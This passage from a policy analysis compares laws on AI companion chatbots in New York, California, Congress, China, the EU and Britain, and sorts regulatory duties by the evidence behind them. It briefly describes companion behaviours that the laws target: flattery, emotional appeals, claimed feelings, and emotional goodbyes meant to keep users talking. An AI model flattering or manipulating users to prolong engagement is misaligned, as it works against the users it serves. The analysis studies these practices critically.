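Four provisions concern what the chatbot appears to be. It must not suggest that it is human, alive or has human emotions, even as a fictional character. It must not imply a personal, professional or authority relationship with the user, or deceive minors about being a machine. The attorney general can also ban other features that simulate companionship.

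Another five bar the chatbot from offering personal opinions or emotional appeals, flattering the user, asking unprompted questions about feelings, putting engagement ahead of its safety rules, or using health or personal information that the user gave in an earlier session or more than twelve hours ago. The remaining three ban sexually explicit material; content that promotes self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse; and encouragement to keep secrets, withdraw from others or avoid professional help.

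Taken literally, some of these bans cover much more than companionship. A 17-year-old couldn't practice a job interview with a chatbot playing the employer. If a girl told a chatbot on Monday that she had stopped eating, it couldn't take that into account on Tuesday. California's rule on memory has an exception for information needed to keep a child safe, but New York's doesn't.

The law also affects adults, because companies must check that users are not minors before offering them these features, and a ticked box isn't enough. Companies must offer at least one method that doesn't rely on government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to them, and they must delete the data afterwards. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

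Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, quotes the head of the campaign group Common Sense Media calling the New York law the country's strongest on children's AI safety. Levy also reports that Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, considers several of the law's categories broad or undefined, so it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and banned behavior begins.

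### Congress and the courts

Congress has not passed a law on AI companions. The GUARD Act would ban them for minors and impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), published by his office. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously in April 2026, and the law firm Covington (2026) described it as awaiting a vote in the full Senate. In late October, Levy was still reporting that Congress had done little to regulate AI.

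States are also using older consumer protection laws. Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed children and deceived adults. Such cases could force companies to disclose internal usage data, which none of the state laws described here makes available to researchers.

### China, the European Union and Britain

China's rules are unusual because they address dependence among adults. They took effect on 15 July 2026 and cover services that imitate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarizes the main duties. Providers may not cater excessively to users or induce dependence, and must let people leave without trying to keep them talking. They may not offer virtual partners or relatives to anyone under 18. Services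 must pass a safety assessment before launch and again when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Fines reach only about $30,000, but regulators can also order a service to stop.

Accounts of China's break reminder differ. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) describes it as mandatory after two hours of continuous use. Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* and Latham & Watkins say it applies only to users who show signs of dependence, which would require providers to identify those users.

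According to Sixth Tone, ByteDance and Alibaba discontinued their companion features on the day the rules began, and Tencent had removed its own two weeks earlier. Operators of other chatbots then reported an influx of users and began to require identification. Adults therefore lost companions that the rules allowed, although ByteDance let users move their data to a sister app. Chinese companies had also removed products over sexual content before, so the new rules may not be the only reason for the withdrawals.

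The European Union has no law specifically on AI companions. Its AI Act requires systems that talk to people to make clear that they are AI, unless that is obvious, and bans manipulative techniques that distort behavior and are likely to cause significant harm. A regulator would find such harm hard to prove for warmth alone, since Kirk and colleagues found that warmth increased attachment without worsening the average person's mental health. Data protection law has had more effect so far. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's developer €5 million, partly because the app had no effective age checks.

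Britain's Online Safety Act covers chatbots that let users share content, such as characters they have made, and requires strong age checks for pornography. But its definition of regulated pornography excludes text-only material, so a written sexual role-play can fall outside the age-check requirement. The Act also largely did not cover one-to-one chatbots when ministers announced in February 2026 that they would close that gap.

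### What Britain requires of gambling operators

British gambling operators have much heavier duties than companion companies in any of these places. They need a license and must verify customers' ages before letting them bet. Since 2025, they have had to limit stakes on online slots to £5 a spin, or £2 for adults under 25. They must monitor indicators such as spending, time and patterns of play, act when these suggest harm, and evaluate whether their action worked. They also pay a levy that helps fund research and treatment.

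Gambling stake limits have no good equivalent for AI companions. A stake limit caps how much money someone can lose in a few seconds, and the size of that loss doesn't depend on the player's reasons for gambling. Time is a poorer measure of harm, because an hour with a chatbot may deprive one person of sleep and have no ill effect on another. A spending cap would make more sense on services that charge per message or image, though no trial has tested one there.

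The duty to act on signs of harm has a better equivalent, but companion companies don't yet have markers of harm as well tested as those used in gambling. China already in effect imposes this duty by requiring companies to respond to users who seem dependent. The duty to evaluate could apply to companion companies immediately, because a company can compare users who got a warning with users who didn't, even without an agreed definition of dependence. California's audits come closest to this, since auditors must describe tests of whether safeguards work, but the law doesn't require those tests to measure what happens to users.

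### Sorting the duties

The table places each duty in one of four groups. "Justified regardless" means the reasons for the duty hold whether or not use escalates. "Trials" means randomized studies of companions support it. "Analogy" means it depends mainly on evidence from gambling, pornography or games. "At odds" means the available evidence is against it.

| Duty | Minors | Adults |
|---|---|---|
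| Crisis protocols | Justified regardless | Justified regardless |
| Disclosure that the chatbot is an AI | Justified regardless | Justified regardless |
| Audits | Justified regardless | Justified regardless |
| Data access for researchers | Justified regardless | Justified regardless |
| Age checks | Justified regardless for sexual content | Justified regardless, but only to protect minors |
| Limits on legal sexual content | Justified regardless | At odds, if escalation is the reason |
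| No obstruction when a user leaves | Trials, in adults | Trials |
| Bans on simulated feelings | Trials, in adults | Trials support a choice, not a ban |
| Break reminders | Analogy | Analogy |
| Dependence monitoring | Analogy | Analogy |
| Time limits | Analogy | At odds |
| Limits on memory | At odds, from adult evidence | At odds |

Duties to help suicidal users and to disclose that the companion is an AI are justified whether or not use escalates. A suicidal user needs help however long they have used the app. Disclosure is a matter of honesty, but it probably won't prevent attachment, since participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial knew they were talking to an AI.

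Audits are justified because companies don't always describe their safeguards accurately, as the missing parental alerts in ChatGPT showed. Exempting smaller companies until 2032 is hard to defend on the evidence, since intimate use is most concentrated in dedicated companions. A cheaper audit for smaller companies would be better than no audit.

Giving researchers access to company data would do most to settle the dispute over escalation, but SB 243, SB 1119 and S9051B don't require it. The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to data from platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, which probably excludes most companion apps. A similar duty for companion providers could start with hours, spending and dates of use, without the text of chats. The state laws start at different times, so researchers could use this data to compare users across states,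 as Baker and colleagues did with sports betting. The comparison would fail if companies applied the strictest state's rules nationwide, so researchers would need to know what each user saw.

Neither keeping sexual content from minors nor banning AI-generated sexual images of children depends on a theory of escalation. But a ban on legal content between an adult and a chatbot, if intended to stop a drift to extreme material, would rest on the content progression thesis. The Zagreb study and the experiments on recommendation systems mostly point against that thesis for typical users. A narrower rule, that a chatbot shouldn't take a scene further than the user has, would protect adults from unwanted advances without restricting what they ask for.

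Age checks are only as useful as the protections they enforce, and they make mistakes. OpenAI's system misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. Requiring adults to prove their age before an explicit chat is a familiar tradeoff, but New York's law requires it before a chatbot can remember their health problems or compliment them, which is harder to justify.

Randomized experiments directly support China's rule that a provider may not obstruct a user's exit. Emotional goodbyes from companions prolonged sessions, but people didn't enjoy the extra time, so adults lose nothing they value if companies stop using these goodbyes.

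The evidence on simulated feelings is more mixed. A colder chatbot would probably reduce attachment, but Kirk and colleagues changed warmth, claimed feelings and self-disclosure together, so the effect of banning claimed feelings alone is unknown. Because warmth did the average adult no measurable harm, the trial justifies a setting that lets adults choose a cooler companion, and perhaps a moderately warm default. Lawmakers can reasonably be stricter for minors, who may find it harder to judge what a chatbot's affection is worth, but no trial reviewed here tested that.

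The case for break reminders rests on an analogy with gambling pop-ups, which stopped about one player in a hundred. The three-hour interval in SB 243 would also miss nearly everyone, since even the heaviest user in the MIT and OpenAI trial averaged less than half an hour a day. Reminders impose so little burden that this evidence is enough to require them, provided that companies test them and can drop them if they backfire.

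A duty to monitor users for dependence would copy the one Britain places on gambling operators. Most of the users flagged would probably not be dependent, so the law should require only mild responses, except when a user mentions suicide.

The evidence on time limits for minors comes from games, where China's limits didn't measurably reduce heavy play overall. California's version may work better because parents can adjust it and companies have to check ages, but a teenager can still open a second chatbot.

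The evidence weighs against a time limit for all adults, which would mostly restrict people whose use is stable and harmless. Limits on memory also look misdirected, because memory made little difference in the only trial that varied it. That trial covered four weeks of adults' conversations and can't settle how memory affects teenagers, so lawmakers who want to limit memory for minors should fund a study of minors. In the meantime, New York could copy California's exception for safety.

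### The dispute over precaution

In its analysis of SB 1119, the California Senate Judiciary Committee argued for acting early. It acknowledged that the full effects of replacing human connection with AI are unknown, especially for children, but cited studies that point to addictiveness and cases in which users harmed or killed themselves. Waiting for certainty has a drawback, because a study that follows 13-year-olds to adulthood takes five years, while companies replace their models every few months.

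That argument is strongest for duties that are cheap and easy to reverse. It is weaker for bans, because the studies of addictiveness mostly questioned people once or recruited people who already felt addicted. Xinhua cites a survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors in which over 20% said they only wanted to chat with AI, not real people. That is worrying, but it doesn't show whether chatbots caused the withdrawal or attracted children who had already withdrawn. The suicides are a strong reason to require crisis protocols, whether or not users are addicted.

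Skeptics see the concern about AI companions as a moral panic. The psychologist Amy Orben has described a cycle in which each new technology, from radio to social media, raises similar fears about the young, and researchers start from nothing each time. That history is a good reason to distrust confident predictions about companions, but it can't show that this fear is wrong, because companions, unlike radio, respond to their users. Orben also complains that evidence arrives too late for policy, which is a reason to give researchers data now.

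Objections about adults' freedom and privacy are stronger. According to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill*, civil liberties and privacy groups have criticized the GUARD Act's language as too broad. Adults can choose to spend evenings on novels or pornography without explaining themselves, and a company that checks their age or scans their chats for dependence learns things they may not want anyone to know. New York requires companies to delete age data and offer an alternative to official identification, which answers much of the concern about age checks but doesn't address scanning.

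Broad definitions can also catch useful tools. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council of New York State objected that an earlier draft covered homework tutors, language apps and accessibility tools. The final law exempts some business and research tools, but only if they can't respond on other topics. A homework tutor that also answers a pupil's worries about exams could still fall under it. OpenAI, which backed SB 1119, praised California's law for preserving responsible uses of memory. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this, but its point fits the trial results.

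Some people would lose support they value if companions were restricted. Zhang (2026), in *China's crackdown on AI companions won't fill the emotional void*, argues that policymakers should find ways to help people who seek social comfort instead of only tackling misuse. The average loss may be small, since the trials don't show that companions cure loneliness, but it could be large for some people, as the grief over Replika's changes showed. Regulators can reduce that harm by requiring companies to give notice before withdrawing a companion, as China does, and to give users time to save their conversations. Even a ban limited to minors could endanger a child who confides in nobody else if it were sudden, so companies should withdraw companions gradually and offer a human contact.
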